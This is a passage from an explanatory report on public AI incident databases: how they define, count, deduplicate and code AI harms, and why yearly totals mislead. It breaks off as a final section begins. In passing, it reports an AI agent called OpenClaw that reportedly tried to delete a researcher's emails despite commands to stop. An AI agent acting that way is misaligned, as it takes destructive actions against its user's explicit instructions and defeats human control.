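# Tracking AI harms over time: incomplete incident records and fading public memory

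## What AI incident records are and what they are meant to show

An AI incident database is a public list of events in which an AI system played a part in some harm. An entry might describe a driverless car that hit a pedestrian, a man police arrested after a false face match, or a mother who paid a ransom because a cloned voice sounded like her daughter. Editors or software collect most entries from news articles. People use the lists to look up individual incidents and to see yearly totals, which are much harder to interpret than they look.

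A widely quoted total comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which held 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index. That is a rise of 55 per cent in recorded incidents. Booth (2026) reported similar growth in TIME, of 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. These figures do not show that the harm AI caused, or the danger it posed, grew at the same rate, although most readers will take them that way.

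The total changes over time. The trade magazine Voice&Data reported 346 incidents for 2025 from the same database, which would make the rise from the same 2024 figure 48 per cent. Editors keep adding incidents to past years, as Stanford HAI mention in a footnote. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) gives the same caution beside its chart. *AI Incident Roundup*, by AIID's lead editor, Atherton (2026), lists 148 incidents that entered the database between May and July 2026. More than thirty of them are dated 2025, and one is dated 2020.

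Use of AI also grew enormously over the same period. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts generative AI at nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years of its arrival. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, cite about 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2025 and about 850 million that December. More use means more chances for something to go wrong, even if each use is exactly as risky as before. And journalists write far more about AI than they did. The other large record, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), carries a note that incidents seem to get more media attention lately but have shrunk as a share of all AI news. (That share isn't a measure of safety either, since it would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI share prices.)

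### Incidents, hazards, near misses and reports

An incident is an event, and a report is a single document, usually a news article, that describes it. A crash that forty newspapers cover is one incident with forty reports, so a rise in reports does not necessarily mean a rise in incidents. Headline writers easily confuse the two.

The definition of an AI incident depends on who keeps the list. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define it as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The working test for "implicates" is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The system need not be the only or main cause. The database's editors record what public sources allege and do not rule on whether it is true.

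A near miss, which AIID calls near harm, occurs when an AI system starts a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, but something outside the system stops it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard stopped it.

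The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, mainly distinguishes between actual and potential harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and legally protected labour or intellectual property rights, or to property, communities and the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such an incident. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) adds two categories more severe than an ordinary incident, the serious AI incident and the AI disaster.

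The two schemes therefore classify near misses differently. Suppose a bank employee stops a customer who is about to send money to a voice-cloning fraudster. AIID counts this as an incident, but under the OECD's wording it is a hazard because nobody has been harmed yet.

AIM and AIID differ more over events that are further from any victim. AIM uses "hazard" broadly. In November 2026 it applied the label to a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over fifteen years, and to Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed American ban on Chinese data-centre parts. AIID would keep both out of its incident count. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes AIID's definition as "eventy". After a backlog of risks without events had built up in the review queue, the paper proposed a separate category for them, the "issue". The OECD's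 stricter category, "incident", is also fairly broad. AIM applies it to the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs while outsourcing work and bringing in AI, on the ground that job losses harm workers' rights.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a survey of the field, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and the OECD deliberately lets each jurisdiction choose its own scope. As a result, a count from the AI Incident Database mixes actual harms with near misses, in proportions that are not well known. In one older set of classifications on the database's site, 41 incidents had caused harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear.

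### Three public databases

AIID began in 2018 as "a humble spreadsheet", according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the machine-learning safety researcher who is now its executive director. The slides explain that the database uses the word "incident" because "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" would all have excluded intentional harm. The database launched publicly in November 2020, according to the AI Incident Database's *Blog*, and the Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation chartered for the purpose, runs it. People submit reports and human editors decide on them. The database had 6,173 reports in May 2026, and by September the newest entry on its front page, AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was Incident 1697. This serial number differs slightly from the number of incidents because editors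 sometimes merge duplicates. The database depends heavily on very few people. The contributor table on the AI Incident Database's *About* page credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, and the next named person with 93.

The OECD's expert group on AI incidents developed AIM with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. AIM's monthly series starts in 2020, and it has used its present method since November 2024. Language models sort news events from around the world into incidents, hazards and everything else, so AIM is much larger than AIID. In mid-November 2026, AIM showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards together. Stanford HAI counted 435 AIM incidents in January 2026 alone, more than AIID had for all of 2025. But the OECD expects the news reports AIM draws on to cover only a subset of the incidents and hazards worldwide.

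AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy) describes itself as an independent, open, public interest initiative. People review its submissions, which can cover older kinds of automation as well as AI, and controversies as well as incidents. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC asks especially for cases of demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. An undated description quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* puts the database at more than 1,000 entries, a figure that is probably well out of date. AIAAIC can include a public controversy over a system that has hurt nobody, while AIID can leave it out, so it would be a mistake to add the databases' counts together or expect their trends to match.

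### Preventing a repeat and measuring a trend

The idea behind AIID comes from aviation. AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* says that aviation became safer partly because airlines and regulators archived and studied what went wrong. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Investigators examine both the machine and the people, and later designers can read their findings. Aviation defines an accident as a case with substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident as one where the risk of an accident rises sharply. A cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns a crew member first. Aviation's "incident" is therefore closer to AIID's near harm than to the OECD's "incident".

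A single good case can be very useful for this purpose. One of Atherton's new entries covers an AI agent called OpenClaw that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop. An engineer about to connect an agent to people's mailboxes would want to know what permissions OpenClaw had, how the user tried to stop it, and why that didn't work. The fix would be much the same whether there were three such cases that year or three thousand. AIID's staff still treat this use as central, and an August 2026 post on their blog argues that incident data gains value when people use it to prevent a recurrence.

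Measuring trends became a goal of incident records later. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk in government, industry and research, and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes one attempt to meet this need, in which language models read AIID's reports and classify each incident under five schemes so that policymakers can follow trends in standardised data. Standardising the labels doesn't make the sample of incidents consistent, and the notes to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledge that voluntary reporting brings some sampling bias and advise readers to treat trends as indicative.

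Measuring a trend in AI incidents requires the same definition, unit of counting and search effort every year, so that a change in the count reflects a change in how often incidents occur. If these stay consistent, the records need little detail about each case, and a list with one line per event is enough.

The two purposes can conflict. In 2026 Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, looked closely at the local press, and then searched for older cases that foreign media had ignored. That search produced at least 15 of the 148 new incidents. These records clearly help people learn how such videos work, since the cases would otherwise have stayed nearly invisible outside the country. But they also create a surge in Kosovo when incidents are plotted by country, and that surge partly reflects what one editor was reading. Atherton explicitly warns against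 treating these clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

Aviation has both an archive of crash investigations and reliable counts of deaths and passenger miles, kept on the same basis for half a century. The 81-fold figure depends on those counts and could not be calculated from even the most thorough archive. AI has a rough version of the archive, but for most kinds of AI harm there is no reliable count of either the harm or how much the systems are used.

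### What a count is made of

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw incident count runs together three things: how much people use AI systems, how often that use does harm, and how likely anyone is to observe and report the harm. Multiplying the three gives an identity:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × capture probability**

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or decisions made. The harm rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and capture probability is the chance that an incident is recorded. Exposure times the harm rate gives the number of incidents that happened, and multiplying that by the capture probability gives the number recorded. The equation holds by definition, but the databases supply only the number of recorded incidents.

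Here is an imaginary chatbot over two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 100 million | 200 million | +100% |
| Harm rate (incidents per million conversations) | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| Incidents that happened | 1,000 | 1,600 | +60% |
| Capture probability | 5% | 6.25% | +25% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 100 | +100% |

Recorded incidents double, although a fix by the developer has made each conversation with the chatbot a fifth less likely to end in harm. The actual number of incidents still rises by 600 from the year before, which is what matters to a health service that has to deal with the consequences. The rest of the apparent rise comes from journalists and editors catching a slightly larger share of incidents. The bottom row would be the same if use and coverage had stayed constant while the harm rate doubled to 20 per million.

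The 55 per cent rise in AIID can be broken down the same way. The ratio between the two years, about 1.55, is the product of the ratios for exposure, harm rate and capture probability. If capture probability stayed the same, a doubling of exposure would mean that the harm rate fell by about 22 per cent, while a 20 per cent increase in exposure would mean that it rose by about 29 per cent. Reading the rise as "AI became 55 per cent more dangerous" assumes that use and coverage either stayed the same or changed in ways that cancelled out, which is very hard to believe for 2025.

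Even this arithmetic makes the total look somewhat more meaningful than it is, because AIID as a whole has no single unit of exposure. Exposure can be measured in miles for robotaxis and conversations for chatbots, but it is hard to say what the unit should be for deepfake investment scams. The identity is most useful for one kind of harm at a time. Mengesha and colleagues examined chatbot replies to Americans who raised suicide or self-harm, and estimated that the number of harmful replies rose from 2024 to 2025 while the rate per conversation fell.

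## Collecting reports and deciding what counts as one incident

The number of recorded incidents depends on two judgements about each news article: whether it describes an incident, and whether that incident is already on the list. Human editors make both judgements at AIID, while AIM relies on language models. The same week of news can add quite different numbers of incidents to the two records.

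### From news article to AIID entry

If a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, any reader can submit the article to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a web form. AIID's editors ask for doubtful cases too, because they hope to settle their criteria by working through candidates. The submitter enters the article's address, title, authors, publication date and full text, along with the date of the event if there is evidence for it, and marks the article as describing an incident or an issue (AIID's word for a risk that hasn't yet led to a harmful event). Submissions then wait in a queue, which has its own page listed in the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries*.

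A small group of people submits the reports. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) thanked 96 named people for submitting more than 3,300 reports. The database's contents probably depend heavily on what these few people happen to read.

An editor applies Atherton and McGregor's five-part test to each submission. The article must describe a specific event and an identifiable AI system. The system must have helped cause what happened, someone or something must have been harmed or nearly harmed, and at least one source must support the essential facts. A chatbot outage fails this test even if thousands of users complain, unless it has a serious consequence such as interrupting emergency care. A lawyer's draft full of invented citations usually fails, but it passes once the lawyer files it with a court. A leak of data that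 a company collected to train an AI system fails if ordinary access controls were at fault, because no AI caused it.

If the article passes, the editor searches the existing incidents for the same companies, systems, places and court cases, including alternative spellings. If the event is already in the database, the editor adds the article as another report on that incident. If a regulator investigates the blocked ambulance six months later, the editor adds the regulator's notice to the same incident, and the incident count stays the same. A qualifying event gets a new incident number only if it isn't already in the database.

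The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, names the developer, the deployer and the people harmed, and chooses a date. The preferred date is that of the harmful event or, for a long episode, the first known harm. If neither is available, the editor uses the date of a lawsuit, complaint or recall, failing that the date of the first public report of the harm, and as a last resort the article's publication date. An article from 2026 about a wrongful arrest in 2023 therefore adds one to the total for 2023.

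Editors can also reclassify a record or remove it from the incident collection if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. For example, a report may cast doubt on the analysis that identified a video as a deepfake.

Collecting and grouping reports takes a lot of work. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes more than 5,000 reports that people had collected and annotated by hand on a tight budget. Software could speed up at least the search for existing incidents. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) took 3,805 reports and 815 incidents from the database, turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and ranked the incidents by similarity to each report. The right incident was among the top three for 98 per cent of the test reports. The figure fell to 77 per cent with titles alone, and a standard keyword method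 reached 58 per cent.

These are good results, but every report in the test belonged to an incident already on the list. The test therefore included no reports of new incidents, where the right answer is "none of these" and the total goes up by one. A tool like this could save an editor much of the searching, but someone would still have to decide whether the best match is the same event.

### The automated route through AIM

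AIM had no public submission process when the OECD described its method, although one was in development. The raw material comes from Event Registry, a news-monitoring service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into clusters, which it calls events. AIM retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". There are about 1,000 of these a day, and they go through four steps:

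1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The models sort the individual articles in the same way, this time from the articles' own text. The most common label among the articles overrides the event's first label. If an event looked like an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard. If no article describes either, AIM drops the event.
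3. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, harm type and severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
4. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini judges whether any of them belongs with it. If none does, AIM gains a new incident or hazard.

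The vote among articles protects against a misleading summary, but it makes the label depend on how the press covered the event. If a minor accident prompted one factual article and two about what might happen next time, AIM could classify the accident as a hazard.

The software runs daily on events that are one to four days old and keeps adding new articles to an event for four days. This catches the peak of coverage for most stories, but the OECD warns that articles published later are likely to enter AIM as a separate event. Harms that lead to long court cases are therefore more likely than others to appear in AIM twice. AIID's editors, by contrast, always group a lawsuit or inquiry with the original incident.

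The OECD's description gives two different figures for how many entries the process produces. One is about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and the other is an average of 30 a day, which come to 3,650 and 10,950 a year. The lower figure is probably out of date, because the 435 incidents that Stanford HAI counted for January 2026 come to 14 a day, not including hazards.

AIAAIC works more like AIID than AIM. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used all three databases in *Whose Risks Count?* and treated both AIAAIC and AIID as records that people curate directly. AIAAIC entries give the date when something occurred, while AIM entries give the date when a news report was published.

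### Events that are hard to separate

The blocked ambulance was an easy case because it involved one vehicle, one place and one day. Paeth and colleagues reviewed a collection of more than 750 incidents to find those hardest to handle under the editing rules.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The incident has no definite start, because it is unclear when the algorithm became part of the decisions, and it has no definite end. Many of the children went into foster care, families faced severe financial burdens, and the government of the day resigned. AIID records all this as Incident 101, so it adds one to a single year in a yearly chart, the same as a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. An editor could also justify recording one incident per family, and the affair would then dominate the counts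 for the years those entries fell in.

Disinformation campaigns are similarly hard to divide into incidents. AIID has one entry for Kremlin-linked groups that allegedly used generative AI to spread propaganda in Latin America, which covers many separate posts and videos. It has another for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, because that video had enough coverage of its own. Atherton and McGregor now explicitly allow a campaign and one of its parts to have separate entries, and a single article can support both, but they tell editors not to create a record for every post. Separate entries make sense for someone looking up the Zelenska video, but they also mean that the same harm can be part of two incidents.

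Incidents are also hard to count when the same system fails many people in the same way. McGregor and colleagues discussed facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. By 2022 AIID had received at least nine reports about these systems, but its editors had not created an incident because they knew of no case in which the software had misidentified someone. If the full list of misidentifications came out, the editors could face a huge number of nearly identical events, and nobody would have time to process them.

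Their solution was the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. A variant's number is added to the end of the original incident's number, so the third variant of Incident 12 would be AIID:12.3. In an accompanying blog post, McGregor and colleagues expected generative AI to make the curve of new incidents "soon become vertical" and presented variants as the way to handle the increase.

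Recording a repeat of a known failure as a variant keeps it from adding to the incident total. If editors did this strictly, the total would roughly equal the number of different ways AI systems had gone wrong. It would be a poor measure of how much harm people suffered, because further victims of a known failure would not increase it.

In practice, some entries in the database cover a single event and others cover many. Atherton and McGregor let editors create a full incident when the variant label would hide differences in actors, places or official responses, and they advise against the label when the system in either event is unknown. Paeth and colleagues note that many car crashes involving the same models have separate entries. Reports often contain too little technical detail to tell whether two crashes had the same cause. Incident 711, however, covers an American regulator's investigation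 of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, and some chatbot entries represent far more cases than that.

AIID's editors chose to include cases of harm to a whole society, although Paeth and colleagues describe them as perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare with others. Incident 348, for example, concerns YouTube's recommendation software, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of an election. It's unclear whether watching them harmed any one viewer. If there was harm, it was to public debate and came from the pattern across a very large number of viewers.

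The current rules are somewhat stricter. When a source reports only a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events, Atherton and McGregor have editors file it as an issue. A new study that found a slight skew in recommendations across millions of users might therefore not count as an incident, while a robot bruising one warehouse worker would. No number of incidents is obviously right for a harm like the skewed recommendations, and a record-keeper would do better to track it separately than to add one to a total.

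### Merging several databases

Many events appear in more than one of the three databases, so anyone who combines them has to find the duplicates. Allmendinger and colleagues combined the databases to compare incidents with what companies disclose to American investors. They took AIID as it stood on 1 September 2026 and the other two databases as they stood a week later. Their combined list has 9,001 incidents dated from January 2016 onwards.

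They first joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article, since these were the safest matches. For AIM events that neither of the other databases covered, they used a language model to read each summary and keep only events in which harm had occurred and AI had played a part, which removed AIM's hazards.

The next step was to find records that might describe the same incident in different words. The software put records in a candidate cluster if their dates were within 45 days of each other and their titles and summaries had a similarity score of at least 0.2. The score, called TF-IDF cosine similarity, compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones, so "Robovan" in both texts would raise it much more than "company". It is 0 when the texts have no words in common and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. A threshold of 0.2 is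 low, which makes sense because the records in a cluster were only possible matches.

A language model then divided each cluster into incidents. It was instructed to join records of the same occurrence, of one continuous episode involving the same system and actor, or of a response to either. It had to keep apart separate events of the same kind, articles rounding up a trend, and similar harms by different actors. When in doubt, it also had to keep records apart, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident".

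An editor had already decided that each AIID and AIAAIC entry was a separate incident, so the model could not merge two of them while dividing a cluster. Pairs with a similarity score of at least 0.3 went through a separate comparison. If that comparison found a match, two more runs checked the pair without access to the first answer, and the majority result of the three was used.

For a study that matches incidents to companies, preferring duplicates to wrong merges is clearly right, because a later reader can find and remove a duplicate, but an incident wrongly merged into another leaves little trace. However, this preference raises the total, since each doubtful pair counts as two incidents. The extra entries are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A death involving a famous company produces months of coverage and many chances for a missed merge, while a small local case might have only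 one article. If the press writes more follow-up stories each year, duplicates will become more common and the trend will look steeper than it is.

Of the 9,001 incidents in the combined list, AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872, and the other 6,129, or 68 per cent, came from AIM alone. A chart of the combined total would therefore mostly follow AIM, including any changes in its news supply or models.

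### Coding the type and severity of harm

A list of incidents is much more useful once each is labeled with the kind and severity of harm. People assigned the first labels, using a scheme that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed for AIID. The scheme separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. By 2024 annotators had applied it to 214 incidents. They repeatedly revised their definitions and examples, which reduced their disagreements but did not end them. Paeth and colleagues attribute this partly to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harm is particularly difficult to label because it may be impossible to tell whether it occurred or merely could have.

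Another scheme on the AIID site, which covers the technical causes of failures, records uncertainty more explicitly. Annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and save the passage they relied on, so a later editor can upgrade or downgrade the label. Severity ratings would benefit from the same approach.

Researchers usually measure agreement between two coders with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would arise by chance:

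**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people each rate 100 incidents, and each marks 10 as severe. They agree on 6 severe incidents and 86 others, or 92 per cent of the total. Two people who each assigned 10 "severe" labels at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Between them, the two raters marked 14 incidents as severe and agreed on fewer than half of those. Severe harms are rare in most incident records, so percentage agreement alone can greatly overstate how consistently raters identify them.

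Language models now do most of the coding. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label all 9,001 incidents, and it had to support each label with an exact quotation from the record or its articles. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed with a human coder's at a kappa of 0.92. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labelled a tenth of the incidents. Over three runs, kappa between the two models was as follows:

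| Label | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Risk type (24 categories) | 0.88–0.90 |
| Who suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm arose (the system, its use or society) | 0.73–0.80 |
| Provider | 0.86–0.92 |
| Deployer | 0.66–0.84 |

These figures are high for this sort of work. The comparison with a human is the most reassuring, because two models from the same company may share biases, which makes their agreement with each other weaker evidence. The lowest figure is for the deployer, the organisation that was using the system, which matters for comparing companies. The study did not rate severity. Kappa also can't reveal errors in the sources, because coders will agree perfectly on a false claim about what an AI system did if every article repeats it.

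The MIT AI Incident Tracker focuses on severity. A language-model system built and run by Arcola AI rates each AIID incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from CSET's scheme. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. MIT says the system agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article will follow. Without a kappa for each category, it is hard to know how much to trust, say, a rise in serious psychological harm.

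The tracker's category totals are easy to misread. One incident can score in several categories. A deepfake that ruins someone's reputation and costs them money appears under both, so the category counts add up to more than the number of incidents. The "negligible" level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a total for "financial harm" that included every rating would cover nearly the whole database. MIT also cautions that the scale rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses.

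AIM's experience shows that assigning these labels can be much harder than finding incidents. According to OECD's *Event Registry data*, the classifiers that AIM used until November 2024 scored 90 out of 100 on identifying whether a sentence described an AI incident, but 76 on severity and only 57 on the type of harm. The score, F1, combines the share of flagged cases that were right with the share of true cases that the software found. The classifiers had little context, since they read only the sentence that mentioned the incident and the two after it.

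The severity scale was also crude. It had one level each for death, serious injury, hazards, and everything else, so losing one's life savings ranked the same as a very minor injury. Today o3-mini assigns AIM's severity labels based on three news articles. This should work better, but the OECD's description of the current method includes no accuracy figures for the labels.

### One event under each set of rules

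An imaginary case shows how the rules work together. On 10 March 2025, a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, and a dozen news outlets cover the accident that week. On 16 June, the pedestrian sues the company that operates the robot, and they settle in June 2026 without an admission of fault.

| | March 2025: accident | June 2025: lawsuit | June 2026: settlement | Likely count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
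| AIID | New incident, dated 10 March | Another report on the same incident | Another report, or a "response" to the incident | 1, in 2025 |
| MIT tracker | Takes the incident from AIID and rates the harm | No new incident | No new incident | 1, in 2025 |
| AIAAIC | New entry, dated by occurrence | Probably an addition to the entry | Probably an addition to the entry | Probably 1, in 2025 |
| AIM | New incident | Possibly a second incident | Possibly a third incident | 1 to 3, perhaps including 1 in 2026 |
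| Combined list of 9,001 | One incident | Same incident by definition | Same incident by definition | 1, or more if a merge fails |

AIM's total is the least certain because the lawsuit comes three months after the four-day window has closed. Event Registry will treat the new articles as a new event, so only the comparison with the ten most similar entries can prevent a duplicate. An article about the lawsuit will probably retell the accident, which makes a match more likely. An article about the settlement might be mostly about money and lawyers, which would make it look more like other settlements. If the match fails, AIM will count the accident again as a 2026 incident, even though the robot hurt nobody that year.

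Allmendinger and colleagues define an incident so that lawsuits and fines belong to the original event. But the accident and the lawsuit are 98 days apart, which exceeds the 45-day limit for a candidate cluster. If AIID's entry links to an article about the lawsuit that AIM also found, the shared link will join the records. Otherwise, a later check between clusters determines whether they are joined, and the rule for doubtful cases favours keeping records separate.

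AIID's count is steadier, but it can lag. If nobody submits the story in 2025 and an editor first hears of it through the settlement, the database's 2025 total rises by one in the summer of 2026.

Suppose the court papers mention twelve earlier collisions involving the same model of robot. AIID's editors could add them as variants, which leaves the total at 1. If the papers give enough detail about the victims and dates, they could create a separate incident for each collision, which makes 13. Or they could treat all the collisions as one ongoing episode and move its date back to the first, possibly into an earlier year. All three choices are defensible under the current rules, although the damage is the same in each case.

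### Signs of a badly built count

Some faults in a count are visible without access to the data behind it:

- The total has no access date. Past years' totals keep changing, and a downloaded copy can lag behind the live site. Atherton and McGregor ask researchers to note the date of the copy they used.
- The unit changes or never appears. Some authors use "cases", "reports" and "incidents" as synonyms. With AIM, the usual slip is to call the combined total of incidents and hazards "incidents".
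- The author has added several databases together and doesn't explain how duplicates came out. A careful merge comes with a time window, a test of similarity and a rule for doubtful pairs. Without these, nobody can tell whether a large total reflects wide coverage or double counting.
- There is no rule for dates. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents in their main analysis, and used the database's own date for the other 865. They published the split and checked that their results held under either date. A chart with no such note may be showing when newspapers ran the stories.
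- Lawsuits, recalls and investigations appear as new incidents, or a sudden jump in one month turns out to be a single court case with many plaintiffs.
- The author used a language model to rate severity and gives no comparison with human coders, or gives only a percentage for a category that hardly ever occurs.

A quick way to check the list for duplicates is to search it for ten well-known harms that led to long court cases. If several appear two or three times, under the dates of the accident, the lawsuit and the verdict, the yearly totals partly reflect the timing of court proceedings.

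## Which harms never reach a public database

Editing rules only matter for harms that somebody has already reported. Mengesha and colleagues believe that the news-based databases hold only a fraction of all AI harms. They describe the way into a database as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: someone is able to notice the harm.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Record: someone documents the harm, and the record survives.
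4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

An incident has to pass all six filters, so its capture probability is the product of six pass rates, each calculated among the incidents that passed the earlier filters. The table compares two kinds of harm using invented numbers. At each filter, 90 per cent of viral chatbot failures pass, but only 40 per cent of the cases in which a lender refuses someone a loan because of a biased credit score.

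| | Viral chatbot failures left | Biased credit refusals left |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that happened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After detection | 900 | 400 |
| After attribution | 810 | 160 |
| After record | 729 | 64 |
| After disclosure | 656 | 26 |
| After capture | 590 | 10 |
| After scope | 531 | 4 |

The database records about 53 per cent of the chatbot failures (0.9⁶) and 0.4 per cent of the credit refusals (0.4⁶). A chatbot failure is 2.25 times as likely as a credit refusal to pass any one filter, but about 130 times as likely to pass all six. Even if biased credit refusals were a hundred times as common as viral chatbot failures, the database would contain more chatbot failures.

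Improving one filter doesn't help much. If 90 per cent of the credit refusals got through the capture filter instead of 40 per cent, the database would hold 9 of them rather than 4. Even if its editors searched foreign newspapers far more thoroughly, they would still miss nearly everyone who never learned that a model had scored them.

### Harms that nobody notices or connects to AI

Many harms, unlike a car crash, have no specific time or place. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples that affect children: growing dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion, and lasting trouble with regulating emotions. These build up in private and rarely produce a single event to report.

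Other harms are visible only when someone compares results across many people. Allmendinger and colleagues' combined list includes one such incident, involving speech recognition software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Stanford researchers ran 19.8 hours of recordings through the five systems and found an average word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Any one speaker would have seen only a bad transcript. The researchers noticed the pattern, traced it to the software and published it, which took the harm through the first four filters at once. The filters are less separate in practice than in the table, and a single investigator can greatly affect whether a harm gets recorded.

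The attribution filter removes harms whose victims don't know that AI was involved. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses "participant" for someone harmed by an AI system that they did not directly sign up to use, such as a job applicant or a shopper. Among AIID incidents that harmed participants, the developer was a third party in 25 per cent and impossible to identify in 32 per cent. These figures cover only cases where somebody found out about the AI. An applicant who gets a standard rejection email usually can't tell whether a person or a program drew up the shortlist, so many similar cases probably never reach the database.

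Failures inside infrastructure can also go unrecorded. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) point out that an AI spam filter like the one used by the Indian operator Bharti Airtel could block legitimate communications. A customer who never receives a message from the bank will probably blame the bank or the network rather than the filter.

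People can also agree that AI was involved without knowing whose it was. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named provider or deployer for 1,706 (45 per cent) of 3,828 incidents involving malicious use.

### Evidence that disappears or stays private

In 2023, fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly circulated among the students. Some students and staff said they had seen the images in private group chats, but the police recovered none of them. The case is in AIID as Incident 597, and Richards and colleagues describe how it became prominent. Parents organised meetings and wrote a report on their dealings with the school. A 14-year-old student started a charity and went to Washington with her mother to press for new laws. If the families had kept quiet, as many would, an editor might have found no public record of the case.

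Mengesha and colleagues imagine a case with no such advocates. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. The example more or less has to be hypothetical, because a documented harm would already have passed through several of the filters.

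The organisation that used the AI often has the best record of what went wrong, but companies have commercial and reputational reasons to keep it private. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to American securities filings, the companies reported only 33 (1.7 per cent) in those filings. Mengesha and colleagues also mention terrorism-related incidents that authorities suppress for national security reasons.

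Private settlements probably also keep some harms out of public databases, if the victim agrees to stay silent before a court or newspaper hears of the case. Direct evidence is scarce. The closest evidence from Allmendinger and colleagues is a group of seven incidents where a company had warned investors about a type of AI risk beforehand and dropped the warning afterwards. Four of these followed settled lawsuits. In 2021, for example, Meta's filings mentioned its agreement to settle lawsuits over a facial recognition feature on Facebook, but the passage was gone by February 2022. These settlements were already public, so they show that a settled dispute can disappear from a company's later documents, but not how many complaints end before the public hears of them.

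### Reports that databases miss or exclude

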